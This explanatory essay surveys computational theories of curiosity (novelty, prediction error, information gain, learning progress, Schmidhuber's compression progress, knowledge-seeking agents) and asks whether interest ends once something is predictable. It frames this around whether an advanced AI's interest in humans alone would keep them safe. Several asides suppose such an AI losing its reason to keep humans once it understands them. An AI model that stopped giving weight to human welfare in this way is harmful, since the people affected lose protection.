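# Does a system's interest in something fade once it can predict it well?

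## What does it mean for a system to find something interesting?

Interest is the tendency of a person, animal or machine to spend attention, time or resources on something for what the system can learn from it, apart from any other use the thing has. A crossword can interest someone for an hour, but the interest ends once the last word is filled in, and hardly anyone rubs out the answers to do the same grid again. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, list this "cessation when satisfied" among the basic properties of curiosity and contrast it with the motivation to get food. An animal that gets food for pressing a lever will press it over and over, but a reader who knows how the hero got out of the locked room has no wish to find out again. They acknowledge that few experiments have checked whether curiosity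 stops at that point.

The same reader may well go back to the bookshop for another novel. Their interest in one book has ended, while their interest in the place that supplies books has grown. In psychology, *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest* draws a similar distinction between situational interest, a passing state set off by something new, and personal interest, a lasting disposition that rests on knowledge and personal value. Even personal interest needs a trigger, such as new information, to become active.

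Does a system's interest in a thing fade once it can predict it well? And would humans stay safe if an AI's interest in them were all that protected them? The second question comes from a claim by Elon Musk, and in a weaker form by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that an advanced AI would spare humans because it finds them interesting. This would be interest-based protection, meaning that the AI has no other reason to keep humans. If such an AI loses interest in whatever it can predict, it could lose that reason at about the time it comes to understand them.

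### Prediction, compression and reward

A system predicts when it assigns probabilities to what will come next. Its prediction error is the gap between what it expected and what it then observed. A common measure of this gap is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the system gave to what happened. An event with p = 1/2 scores 1 bit, and an event with p = 1/1024 scores 10 bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses the game Twenty Questions as an illustration, in which the answers to twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one object among about a million.

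The same number is also the length of a code, in bits. Suppose two clerks record the weather in a town where it rains on one day in a hundred. One treats rainy and dry days as equally likely and needs 1 bit a day, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 days. The other gives rain a probability of 1/100 and can use a code that takes about 0.014 bits for each dry day and 6.6 for each rainy one, which stores all 1,000 days in about 81 bits. Good prediction allows compression because common events can be given short codes.

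A technique called arithmetic coding can use a fraction of a bit for a day, to a very close approximation, because it encodes the whole record at once. The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, each as wide as the probability of one possible next symbol. It keeps the slice of the symbol that occurred, divides that slice in the same way, and continues to the end of the record. If the model gave high probabilities to the symbols that occurred, the final slice is wide, and a few binary digits are enough to specify a number inside it.

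Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with language models. The ordinary compression program gzip shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 32.3% of its size, and the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 shrank it to 8.9%. Neither could compress random data, which has no pattern to anticipate. Gzip left it at 100% of its size, and Llama 2 made it slightly longer. The 8.9% figure for Wikipedia excludes the model itself, which is needed to unpack the file. When the researchers included Llama 2's size, the total was about fourteen times the size of the original text.

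To seek anything out, a machine needs a reward as well as the ability to predict. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, along with a new situation. Over many rounds it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, to collect more total reward. Whoever sets the reward can therefore steer the agent without spelling out what it should do. The reward usually comes from a task, such as the score in a game, and is called extrinsic. An intrinsic reward is one the agent gives itself for changes in its own knowledge. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, illustrate the difference with a borrowed example of two students who have the same mathematics homework, one doing it because it is interesting and the other for the grade.

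Designers often combine intrinsic and extrinsic reward in a weighted sum, r = α·r_int + β·r_ext. If β is zero, the agent works only for knowledge. An AI that kept humans only because it found them interesting would be in that position with respect to humans.

### Five measures of interest

The field goes back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's work in the 1950s and 1960s. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), he described curiosity as a drive triggered by novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity. Computer scientists have since proposed formulas for what an agent should find interesting, and five of these formulas differ in ways that affect whether interest lasts.

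Novelty is the simplest measure of interestingness. A thing is interesting if the agent has rarely met it, so a reward for novelty might be 1/n on the nth encounter, which is 1 the first time and 0.01 the hundredth. This requires no understanding, but it does require a decision about what counts as meeting the same thing again. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) points out that in a world too large to visit in full, the measure depends completely on that decision.

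A reward for prediction error increases with how wrong the agent's prediction was, usually measured by the −log₂ p above. Information gain instead measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The agent starts with probabilities over several hypotheses about the world and updates them after observing something. The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones, which is the sum over hypotheses of p_new · log₂(p_new / p_old).

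Prediction error can persist after information gain has fallen to zero. If a coin is either fair or two-headed, and an observer thinks both equally likely, the observer gives tails a probability of 1/4 on the first toss. When that toss comes up tails, the prediction error is 2 bits and the information gain is 1 bit, because the observer now knows that the coin is fair. Every later toss still has a prediction error of 1 bit but provides no information gain.

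Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, proved the general relation for an ideal learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

expected prediction error = expected information gain + irreducible noise

Irreducible noise is the part of a source that learning can't make predictable. For the first toss of the coin, the 0.81 bits of uncertainty consist of 0.31 bits of information gain and 0.50 bits of noise. Learning uses up the information gain but not the noise.

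Learning progress is the rate at which prediction error falls. Elmoznino and colleagues write it for a single observation as log p_after − log p_before, which measures how much better the model would predict that observation after learning from it. Robotics researchers more often compare average errors on an activity over a period of time. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, warn that this is difficult because performance fluctuates. Over a short period, luck can look like progress, and a longer comparison may take more time and data than the learner has.

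Schmidhuber built his theory of curiosity on compression progress, the number of bits a system saves when it finds a shorter description of data it already holds. The description includes both the model and whatever the model fails to predict. Llama 2 predicts Wikipedia well, but it is a poor way to compress one gigabyte of it because the size of the model counts too. A system can make progress without any new observation. For example, someone who has stored a long list of numbers and then notices that they are the squares in order can replace the list with the rule.

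Herrmann and Schmidhuber regard information gain, learning progress and compression progress as closely related, though none includes the others. They also see a drawback in all three, which measure how much an agent has learned only after it has learned it, whereas the agent has to choose where to look beforehand. When people call something interesting, they often mean that there seems to be more to discover in it, and an agent likewise has to act on the progress it expects. Because that expectation can be wrong, the agent may lose interest in something it could still learn a lot from, or stay interested in something it can learn nothing more from.

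### A clock, static on a screen and an unfamiliar game

An observer can look at three things: a clock whose mechanism it already understands, a screen of random black and white dots, and a board game it has never seen but could learn.

| Measure | Understood clock | Static | Unfamiliar game | Does interest end at mastery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Low | High if every frame counts as new, low if all count as "static" | High, then falls with exposure | Not reliably |
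| Prediction error | About zero | High permanently | High, then falls to the level of the noise | Only if no noise is left |
| Information gain | Zero | Zero once the observer knows it is noise | High, then falls to zero | Yes |
| Learning progress | Zero | Zero | Positive, then falls to zero | Yes |
| Compression progress | Zero | Zero | Positive, then falls to zero | Yes, once no shorter description remains |

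The measures give mostly similar results for the clock and, at the start, for the game, but different results for static. Static on a screen of 100 by 100 dots has a prediction error of 10,000 bits per frame, and practically no frame ever repeats, so an agent rewarded for errors or new pictures could watch it forever. Real artificial agents have got stuck this way. An agent rewarded for information gain, learning progress or compression progress has no reason to keep watching.

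A system has mastered something when further observation no longer improves its predictions, whether or not those predictions are perfect. An observer that knows each dot is a fair coin toss predicts the static as well as anyone ever will, so it has mastered the static just as it has mastered the clock. But it still makes errors about the static, so if interest is prediction error, its interest in the static continues indefinitely after its interest in the clock has ended. An AI with that kind of interest might go on watching humans it had understood as fully as possible, as long as their behaviour stayed noisy, but television static would hold its interest at least as well.

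Novelty depends on exposure rather than understanding, so an agent can tire of a game it never learned to play, or find every position new long after it has stopped improving. Compression progress depends on the size of the model as well as its accuracy, so on this measure interest can outlast good prediction for a while. An astronomer who predicts eclipses perfectly from a thick book of tables can't become more accurate, but replacing the tables with a short law would still be progress.

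Some theories of human curiosity use the rule of thumb that an observer should prefer what it half knows. Ten and colleagues show why this rule fails. If a screen switches at random between black and white, an observer guessing its colour will be right half the time, however long it watches. Its competence stays intermediate, so the rule keeps it watching. Learning progress avoids this problem because it measures the change in competence, not the level.

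An agent can also leave an activity before its interest in it reaches zero, because its attention depends partly on what else is available. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describes a learner choosing among four activities. It can already predict one, another is too hard for it to learn, and the other two are learnable at different speeds. A learner that follows learning progress starts with the activity where its errors fall fastest. When improvement there begins to level off, it switches to the other learnable activity.

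### Interest, liking, usefulness and care

In ordinary speech, finding something interesting often means thinking well of it, which may account for much of the appeal of interest-based protection. Experiments on people suggest treating interest and approval separately. In *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, Graf and Landwehr (2017) had 424 people look at abstract pictures and asked some of them to think hard about a title for each. People got more pleasure from pictures they found easy to take in, and were more interested in pictures that were difficult at first but became easier as they worked on them. This looks a lot like learning progress, although participants reported only a feeling of ease and nobody measured their predictions.

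People also seek out things they find unpleasant. Oosterwijk (2017), in *Choosing the negative*, showed students pairs of small images for two seconds and let them choose which to see at full size. In the first main study, they picked scenes of people in war, accidents or attacks over neutral images 62% of the time. They picked close-ups of mutilated bodies less often, but still 43% of the time.

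Interest is also separate from usefulness. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) offered 40 people the chance to learn immediately how much a coin flip had won them, in exchange for painful heat on the forearm. Knowing was of no use, since they received the winnings either way, but they still accepted the highest level of pain in nearly half of the trials. They accepted pain more often when more money was at stake, so their feelings about the money probably influenced them, along with any pure wish to know. Conversely, people keep a clock on the wall for years after it has stopped being interesting, because it tells the time. An AI might likewise keep humans for some job they did, and their safety would then depend on that job.

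A system can find something interesting without caring about it, since caring about it means giving weight to how it fares for its own sake. A beetle collector can be fascinated by beetles and kill every one he studies. Each of the five measures of interest depends on what the observer has encountered, expects, believes or can describe, and none includes a term for the welfare of what it observes. If an agent could learn as much from a miserable human as from a flourishing one, it would get the same intrinsic reward from both.

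## Why does interest end with understanding in Schmidhuber's theory?

In Schmidhuber's theory, interest ends with understanding by definition. The agent is rewarded for compression progress, which means finding shorter descriptions of something. Once it stops finding them, it gets no more reward from that thing, however beautiful or intricate it is. Schmidhuber chose this definition after seeing a serious flaw in one of his earlier designs, which rewarded agents for their mistakes.

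### From errors to improvements

Schmidhuber's first curious agent, from 1990, had a world model that predicted what the agent would sense next and a controller that chose the agent's actions. The controller received reward whenever the model was wrong. He expected this reward to fade, because the model's predictions of a situation usually improve as the situation recurs. The controller would then get "bored", as he put it in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), and turn to parts of the environment that the model could not yet predict.

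But in a partly random environment, the controller would keep returning to the random parts, just as an agent rewarded for errors could watch static forever. The controller could also get stuck on a pattern too complicated for the model to learn.

In 1991 Schmidhuber therefore began rewarding the controller for improvements in the model. An extra module estimated how reliable the model's predictions were in each situation, and the controller earned reward when that estimate changed. Predictions of a random event stay unreliable, so the estimate settles and the reward stops. He tested the idea in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions to the agent were partly random and partly regular. The model's error on the regular reactions fell up to ten times as fast as under random exploration. The curious agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve, while the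 random explorer wasted much of its time elsewhere.

Schmidhuber and his colleagues tried other versions of the idea during the 1990s. A 1995 version used information gain as the reward. In a 1997 version, two modules proposed small computations and bet on the results, and the winner took reward from the loser. Neither module could gain from a result that both could already predict, so each had to keep looking for computations whose results the other would predict wrongly.

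In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber described the same drive in terms of compression. He wrote that "known beauty is boring" in the absence of other rewards.

### Beauty and its rate of change

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the fullest account of how such an agent would work. It stores everything it has ever sensed and done. A compressor takes the place of the world model and keeps looking for a shorter description of this history. Whenever the compressor improves, the controller receives a reward:

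reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is the history up to and including the latest observation, p_old and p_new are the compressor before and after learning, and C is the number of bits it takes to describe the history. The agent has to test both versions of the compressor on the same history, because otherwise the bits added by new observations could hide the improvement.

C can also include running time. In one of Schmidhuber's versions, making the description run twice as fast counts as much as shortening it by one bit. An agent that already had the shortest possible law for something could still gain a little by finding a faster way to calculate with it, but even a thousandfold speed-up would count for only about 10 bits.

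The theory also includes a definition of beauty. In the notation of *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber's overview of 2010, the beauty of some data D for an observer O is minus the number of bits O currently needs to describe D. Interestingness is the rate at which this beauty grows:

interestingness = dB/dt

A thing can therefore be very beautiful but completely uninteresting. Schmidhuber illustrates this with his own drawing of a woman's face, built from a simple geometric grid. Viewers tend to notice that the features fit together, even if they can't say how. He holds that the face stays interesting until viewers stop finding new regularities in it, and then becomes boring even to those who still find it beautiful.

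Schmidhuber's controller earns reward only while the description of its history is getting shorter, so it would soon leave a dark room, where there is hardly anything to shorten. If it were rewarded for having a short description, it could stay there, because every moment is like the last and the whole history compresses to almost nothing. Schmidhuber raises this problem against a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, whose agents act to reduce their prediction errors.

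### A patterned string and a random string

Suppose an agent has a 1,000-bit record made up of a 50-bit block repeated 20 times, and four of the bits in the block are 1s. At first the agent sees no pattern and stores the record as it is. Then it notices that only 8% of the bits are 1s, so it can use a code that takes about 0.12 bits for each 0 and 3.6 bits for each 1, or about 400 bits for the whole record. When it later notices the repetition, it needs only the 50 bits of the block and perhaps 10 more for the instruction to write it 20 times.

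| What the agent has noticed | Length of its description | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 bits | – |
| 1s are rare | 400 bits | 600 |
| The same block keeps repeating | 60 bits | 340 |
| Nothing more | 60 bits | 0 |

The rewards add up to 940 bits, the difference in length between the original description and the final one. The agent would have earned the same total if it had noticed the repetition straight away. Since no description can be shorter than zero bits, a fixed record of 1,000 bits cannot yield more than 1,000 bits of reward in total.

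The agent will almost certainly get no reward from a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses, because it needs about 1,000 bits to describe the record both before and after studying it. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

In the patterned record, the reward stopped at 60 bits, but a shorter description exists. There are 230,300 ways to place four 1s among 50 positions, and 18 bits are enough to identify the one the block uses. The whole record would then fit into fewer than 40 bits. An agent that never finds this description will still lose interest in the record, because it has stopped making progress. This can happen well before it fully understands the record.

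### Where the agent goes next

The controller chooses the actions it expects to be rewarding, so when a string stops producing reward, the agent turns to something else. Schmidhuber's overview gives the example of a world full of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains noise. The agent learns to open the next unopened red box. It has no reason to look into an old box again, but it stays interested in red boxes as long as there are new ones to open.

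Interest can also return to old data. In Schmidhuber's theory, an agent can have "fun" by gathering new observations and learning to compress them, or by finding a better description of the data it already has. Physicists did both with gravity. Newton's law gave a short description of many observations of falling objects and planets, and Einstein's theory later accounted for small deviations that Newton's left unexplained.

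When the agent can still make progress on several subjects, its controller has to predict how quickly the reward from each will decline as the agent learns. Schmidhuber warns that traditional reinforcement-learning methods are not guaranteed to make the best choices when rewards decline in this way.

How interesting something is also depends on the observer. The decimal digits of π pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness, so an agent that can only learn which digits tend to follow others would treat them as noise and get no reward. An agent that can search for programs might discover the short one that calculates π, and could then replace a million stored digits with a few lines of code. Similarly, people who have studied the rules of Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to appreciate it more than people who haven't, and Schmidhuber suggests this is because its structure is harder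 for untrained listeners to find.

How interesting an object is also depends on what the observer already knows. Herrmann and Schmidhuber account for this by measuring how far the object and the agent's existing history compress together. An object may contain patterns of its own, but it can also help the agent shorten its description of older data. The Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Greek and Egyptian, was valuable to scholars largely because it helped them read other Egyptian inscriptions they had already copied but couldn't understand.

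So how interesting humans are to an AI depends on the AI. One AI might lose interest in them at a point where another, with different methods or memories, would still be making discoveries.

### Can an observer tell that nothing is left?

An agent usually can't be sure that it has exhausted a subject and can leave it, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given record. Its current description may not be the shortest. The obvious way to estimate how much progress is still to come is to look at the progress made so far.

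Herrmann and Schmidhuber worked out how good a guide this is. They consider a curve that shows how the length of the best description of something changes as the observer puts in more effort. The curve is flat for long stretches and drops at each breakthrough. They ask how likely it is to drop again, given the curve so far.

The chance of another breakthrough depends mostly on the stagnation length, which is the distance from the last breakthrough to the present, measured by the complexity of the models the observer has considered. Suppose an observer has shortened a record to 400 bits using a model of 20 bits, and no model of up to 60 bits has produced a further breakthrough. The stagnation length is then 40, and the chance that another breakthrough remains is roughly 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion. Each additional bit of stagnation halves that chance. The actual formula also contains a correction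 factor that can be as large as a power of the record's length, so the example shows how steeply the chance falls but doesn't give precise odds.

The proof works by counting strings. In the example, the 20-bit model captures the pattern and the other 380 bits record details that the model leaves open. These details can vary freely, so about 2³⁸⁰ strings would have produced the same curve so far and have descriptions that will never get any shorter. A string with a breakthrough still to come would need a model of at least 60 bits and a total description of fewer than 400, which leaves fewer than 340 bits for details, so there are only about 2³⁴⁰ such strings. The observer can't tell from the curve which kind it has, but strings with no breakthrough to come outnumber the others by about 2⁴⁰ to one.

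Counting strings in this way assumes that all strings of the same length are equally likely. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call this assumption the Length Prior and compare it to a monkey typing bits at random. A prior is the set of probabilities an observer starts with. They also consider a monkey that types random programs, where the observer sees only the programs' output. This gives the Algorithmic Prior, under which strings with short descriptions are more likely.

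Under the Algorithmic Prior, the chance of another breakthrough still falls exponentially, but in the example it is about 340 times as high as under the Length Prior. If a breakthrough comes, the observer can expect to save about 170 bits, compared with 2 under the Length Prior. The expected progress is therefore almost 29,000 times as large, although it is still tiny after such a long stagnation.

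Under the Speed Prior, which also penalizes programs that take a long time to run, the chance of a further breakthrough is practically zero. An observer who assumes this prior will treat the best description found so far as final.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure effort in these theorems by converting complexity into running time with the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before it stops. This makes their results independent of any particular computer. The function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, and most of the running times in the theorems are physically impossible.

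They therefore also tested short programs with realistic running times, using three very simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. They ran about 120 million programs in a string-rewriting system called 2-Tag, 34 million in a cellular automaton called Rule 110, and 2.3 billion in a minimal programming language called BF. Each program ran for up to 100,000 steps. For outputs that several programs produced, they measured how much shorter the best program became with more time. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement was left on average. The results for the Speed Prior were less pessimistic than the theorems, especially in Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

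This is good evidence for the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a learner should stay with whatever has taught it something recently. Herrmann and Schmidhuber found that the size and number of earlier breakthroughs matter very little compared with how recent the last one was, whereas many existing curious agents rely mainly on the size of the latest gain. But the rule describes an average over huge collections of strings, and some strings still produce a breakthrough after a very long wait. Similarly, someone in 1900 who judged gravity by the time since Newton's law would have thought the subject finished, but general relativity followed in 1915.

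Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the rule to be least reliable for things that have regularities at many scales, such as living organisms and the weather. They think a long history of discoveries about such things should be evidence that more will follow, but they have not found a prior that would favour things of this kind. They add that an experienced agent can use its knowledge of a subject as well as the shape of the curve. For example, a mathematical proof might justify more patience than a noisy recording.

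An AI that had learned nothing new about humans for a long time would have some reason to think there was nothing left to learn, but no proof. How long it kept trying would depend on its prior, and the theorems don't determine which prior suits human behaviour.

### Does the theory explain too much?

Schmidhuber applies compression progress to science, art, music and jokes. The idea fits science best. Hudson, a researcher at Australia's science agency, CSIRO, who took up Schmidhuber's idea about beauty and insight, considers the connection to science "reasonably transparent", since a scientific law is a short description of many observations. It is much less clear what someone compresses while listening to a song.

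Schmidhuber expects listeners to avoid a song they have just heard ten times in a row, and one too strange to follow. Yet many people return to favourite songs for years. He attributes some of this to other sources of pleasure, such as the memory of a first kiss. He also allows that people can feel compression progress without knowing which of their memories became easier to compress. With both allowances, almost any taste in music can fit the theory unless someone measures how well the listener predicts the song.

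Much of the evidence Schmidhuber gave in 2008 was anecdotal, including the grin he saw in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling three balls. He also cited 2005 work by Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti, who found that information gain explained some patterns of visual attention better than earlier measures. For a direct test, he suggested having people learn to predict sequences of events and report how rewarding they found it. Experimenters could then check whether the reward was strongest when predictions were improving fastest and vanished once improvement stopped.

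In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Moshe Looks (2010) accepts Schmidhuber's principle but argues that it needs two qualifications before it describes people. One is that people don't value all compression equally. They care about faces and relationships, but would be bored by a device that produced random-looking digits and then revealed the short seed that generated them, even though the seed would save many bits. Looks proposes multiplying compression progress by a weight for how much the data matter to the observer.

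Such a weight could make an AI prefer learning about humans to learning about other things. But it would not keep the AI interested in humans once the AI stopped learning about them, because the weight would then be multiplied by zero.

Looks also argues that people tend to use up their rewards too fast. He relies on earlier research suggesting that people value a reward r, t units of time away, at roughly r/(1 + t), which is called hyperbolic discounting. Someone who discounts this way and can have 10 units of pleasure today or 18 tomorrow will take the 10, because tomorrow's 18 is worth only 9 today. Five days earlier, the same person would have preferred to wait, because the two options were then worth about 1.7 and 2.6. A reader may likewise plan to enjoy a detective story slowly and then turn straight to the last page.

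For this reason, Looks argues, people prefer experiences that limit how fast they can take in something new, even when they could in principle get more from an experience that let them set the pace. He suggests that the most satisfying works of art limit the pace in this way. He offers no experiment of his own, but the idea would help explain the appeal of a weekly television serial, which compression progress alone doesn't obviously account for.

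Pacing can make interest last longer, but it doesn't give the viewer more to learn. A serial has the same plot whether someone watches it over ten weeks or in one night. An AI might not need pacing. Schmidhuber recommends that agents avoid discounting future rewards wherever possible, and an agent that did so would not be tempted to spoil the rest of a book by skipping to the last page.

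## Does interest run out completely, or only shrink?

Both can happen. A learner choosing among a finite list of explanations will eventually have nothing more to learn, so its interest, measured as information gain, will run out. A learner estimating a quantity it can always pin down more precisely will gain less and less from each observation, but never quite nothing. Schmidhuber's agent can get at most 1,000 bits of reward from a fixed 1,000-bit record, but many sources keep producing new observations, so any limit on what an agent can learn from them must come from something other than the length of the record.

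### A list of hypotheses

Suppose a learner has K hypotheses about a source and gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_K. The entropy of these probabilities, written H, measures how uncertain the learner is:

H = p₁ · log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ · log₂(1/p₂) + … + p_K · log₂(1/p_K)

Entropy is zero when the learner is certain, and it reaches its maximum of log₂ K bits when all K hypotheses are equally likely. The expected information gain from an observation is the amount by which the learner can expect its entropy to fall:

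expected gain = H before − average H after

The average covers every result the learner might observe, weighted by how likely the learner thinks each one is. Since entropy can't fall below zero, the expected gains from all observations together can't exceed the entropy the learner started with. A learner with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses can expect to gain at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, even if it keeps observing forever. If its observations are noisy, it might need thousands of them to gain all 10 bits, but it would gain no more in total.

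The learner starts with 1 bit of entropy about whether the coin is fair or two-headed, and the tosses gradually use it up. On average, the first toss provides 0.31 bits of information, the second 0.24, the third 0.17 and the fourth 0.11. Over an endless series of tosses, these average gains add up to exactly 1 bit.

Even an infinite list of hypotheses can leave little uncertainty about which one is true. If the first has a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the entropy is only 2 bits.

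The limit applies to the gain a learner expects, and that expectation can be wrong. Someone who is 99% sure of one hypothesis and gives the only alternative 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so further observation seems barely worthwhile. But if the alternative is true, finding this out would provide 6.6 bits.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

The same limit applies to knowledge-seeking agents, idealized agents whose only goal is to find out which world they are in. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed the first of these, an agent that would explore its world as completely as possible without needing a teacher or an outside reward.

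The agent has a list of possible environments. Each environment, written ν (nu), is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation, given the agent's action and everything that has happened so far. The agent gives each environment a weight w(ν), which is the probability it assigns to that environment being the true one. The agent's own prediction, ξ (xi), is the weighted average of all the environments' predictions.

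Orseau's first agent sought observations to which ξ gave a low probability. This works in a world without chance, where an observation can surprise the agent only if the environments on its list disagree about it. In a world with chance, the agent has the same weakness as Schmidhuber's first curious agent. Orseau acknowledged in a 2013 interview with MIRI, an AI safety institute, that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*).

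Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by rewarding information gain instead of surprise. The expected gain from an action can be written as

expected gain = sum over ν of w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

where KL(ν ‖ ξ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predictions of ν from the average prediction ξ. The formula measures how much the environments disagree about what will happen. Once the agent knows that a screen shows static, all the environments it still takes seriously give each dot a 50% chance of being white. The average is then 50% too, every divergence is zero, and the static earns the agent nothing.

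Suppose the agent's world contains only two buttons, one that tosses a fair coin and one that lights a lamp, which is either always red or always blue. After one press of the second button, the agent knows the lamp's colour. If it has no other goals, it is then indifferent between pressing either button again and pressing neither.

Orseau and colleagues also showed that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. It can therefore lose interest in something it has never tried if what it has learned elsewhere already lets it predict what would happen.

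This agent's total gain cannot exceed the entropy of w, its prior over environments. The prior covers every environment that a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many of these, so the entropy is finite only if the weights fall quickly enough. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment ν, and ε is a small positive number that makes the entropy finite.

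Cohen and colleagues gave their agent, Inq, a task as well as curiosity. Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and otherwise does whatever it predicts will earn the most reward. They proved that this probability falls to zero. The reason, according to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), is that "there is only a finite amount of information to gain".

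An agent's probability of exploring can fall toward zero without exploration ever stopping. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. It would explore about 14 times in its first million steps and probably once or not at all in the next million, but it would never stop for good.

An agent with a task can also stop learning too early, because it puts the task ahead of learning. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) gives a minimum weight on curiosity that guarantees the agent's beliefs will settle on the truth. The number of observations the agent needs depends on the entropy of its prior, how easily it can tell the hypotheses apart, and how curious it is.

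A limit exists even if the entropy of the prior is infinite, provided the true environment has a weight w above zero. The average prediction ξ then assigns any record at least w times the probability that the true environment assigns it. The agent therefore needs at most log₂(1/w) more bits to encode its observations than an agent that knew the true environment from the start, however long the record gets. With a weight of one in a million, that is at most 20 extra bits. This argument fails when the truth is one point on a continuous scale, because each single point has zero weight.

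### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ (theta), and the learner starts with a uniform prior, under which every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The formulas are simpler in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

Before the first flip, the learner gives heads a probability of 1/2, so its expected prediction error is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Averaged over all possible values of θ, 0.5 nats of this is irreducible noise, and the other 0.193 nats are the expected information gain.

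After n flips, k of them heads, the learner gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. If it has seen seven heads in ten flips, for example, it predicts heads with probability 8/12. Subtracting the noise from the expected error at each flip gives these results:

| Flip | Expected gain from this flip (nats) | Total expected gain so far (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.193 | 0.19 |
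| 10th | 0.042 | 0.85 |
| 100th | 0.0049 | 1.90 |
| 1,000th | 0.00050 | 3.04 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.0000005 | 6.49 |

For large n, the learner gains about 1/(2n) nats from the nth flip and about ½ ln n − 0.42 nats in total. The gain from each flip tends to zero, but the total grows without limit because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. This growth is extremely slow. At one flip per second, the learner would need about 35 years to gain 10 nats and about 17 billion years to gain 20.

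The factor of ½ comes from the precision of the estimate. After n flips, the learner has narrowed θ to a range whose width is proportional to 1/√n. The number of values it can tell apart therefore grows as √n, and ln √n is ½ ln n. To learn one more decimal place of θ, it needs a hundred times as many flips.

The learner never completely masters the coin, because each flip can still improve its predictions slightly. But it will eventually stop if it ignores gains below some minimum. A learner that leaves once the next flip is worth less than 0.001 nats will leave after about 500 flips, having gained about 2.7 nats. Whether an AI would stop at such a point depends on the resources the observation takes and what else it could be doing.

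Whether interest in the coin ends or only fades also depends on the learner's prior. A learner that only considers biases in whole percentages has 101 hypotheses, so it can expect to gain at most 4.6 nats of information about the bias in total.

### More things to estimate

Many sources have more than one unknown quantity, or parameter. A six-sided die of unknown bias has five, because the probabilities of five faces determine the sixth. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) derives the general pattern. With d parameters, the total gain from n observations grows as (d/2) · ln n nats, so the nth observation adds about d/(2n) nats.

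A more complicated source holds a learner's interest longer, in proportion to its number of parameters. The learner that gives up at 0.001 nats leaves the coin after about 500 flips, the die after about 2,500 rolls, and a source with a million parameters after about 500 million observations. Interest declines in the same way in all three cases.

The rule holds only when the learner has many more observations than parameters. Even then, counting parameters can mislead. Bialek and colleagues describe a source whose single parameter sets how rapidly a wave-shaped probability curve oscillates. If very rapid oscillation is possible, the learner can nearly always find some wrong value whose peaks fall on the few points it has seen. More data may not help for a long time, until they rule out all the wrong values and the estimate moves quickly to the right one. Bialek and colleagues compare such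 sudden changes to "aha!" moments.

### Three kinds of growth

Bialek and colleagues used a measure they call predictive information, which doesn't require a list of hypotheses or parameters. It is the amount of information that the first n observations of a source provide about its entire future. Its growth rate is the number of extra bits the learner needs to encode the next observation, compared with someone who had already watched the source forever, so this rate measures how much the learner's predictions can still improve. The researchers found three kinds of growth.

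Predictive information stays finite if the source is very regular or has a short memory. If an observer knows that a lighthouse flashes once every 60 seconds, seeing one flash is enough to predict all the later ones. An observer who measures time in whole seconds gains log₂ 60, or about 6 bits, from that flash. Predictive information also stays finite if the source's next state depends only on its present one, according to known probabilities. The future of such a source may be very noisy, but once the present state is known, earlier observations don't help to predict it.

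Predictive information grows logarithmically if the source, like the coin and the die, follows a fixed rule with a limited number of unknown parameters. It also grows logarithmically in some physical systems on the border between regular and chaotic behaviour.

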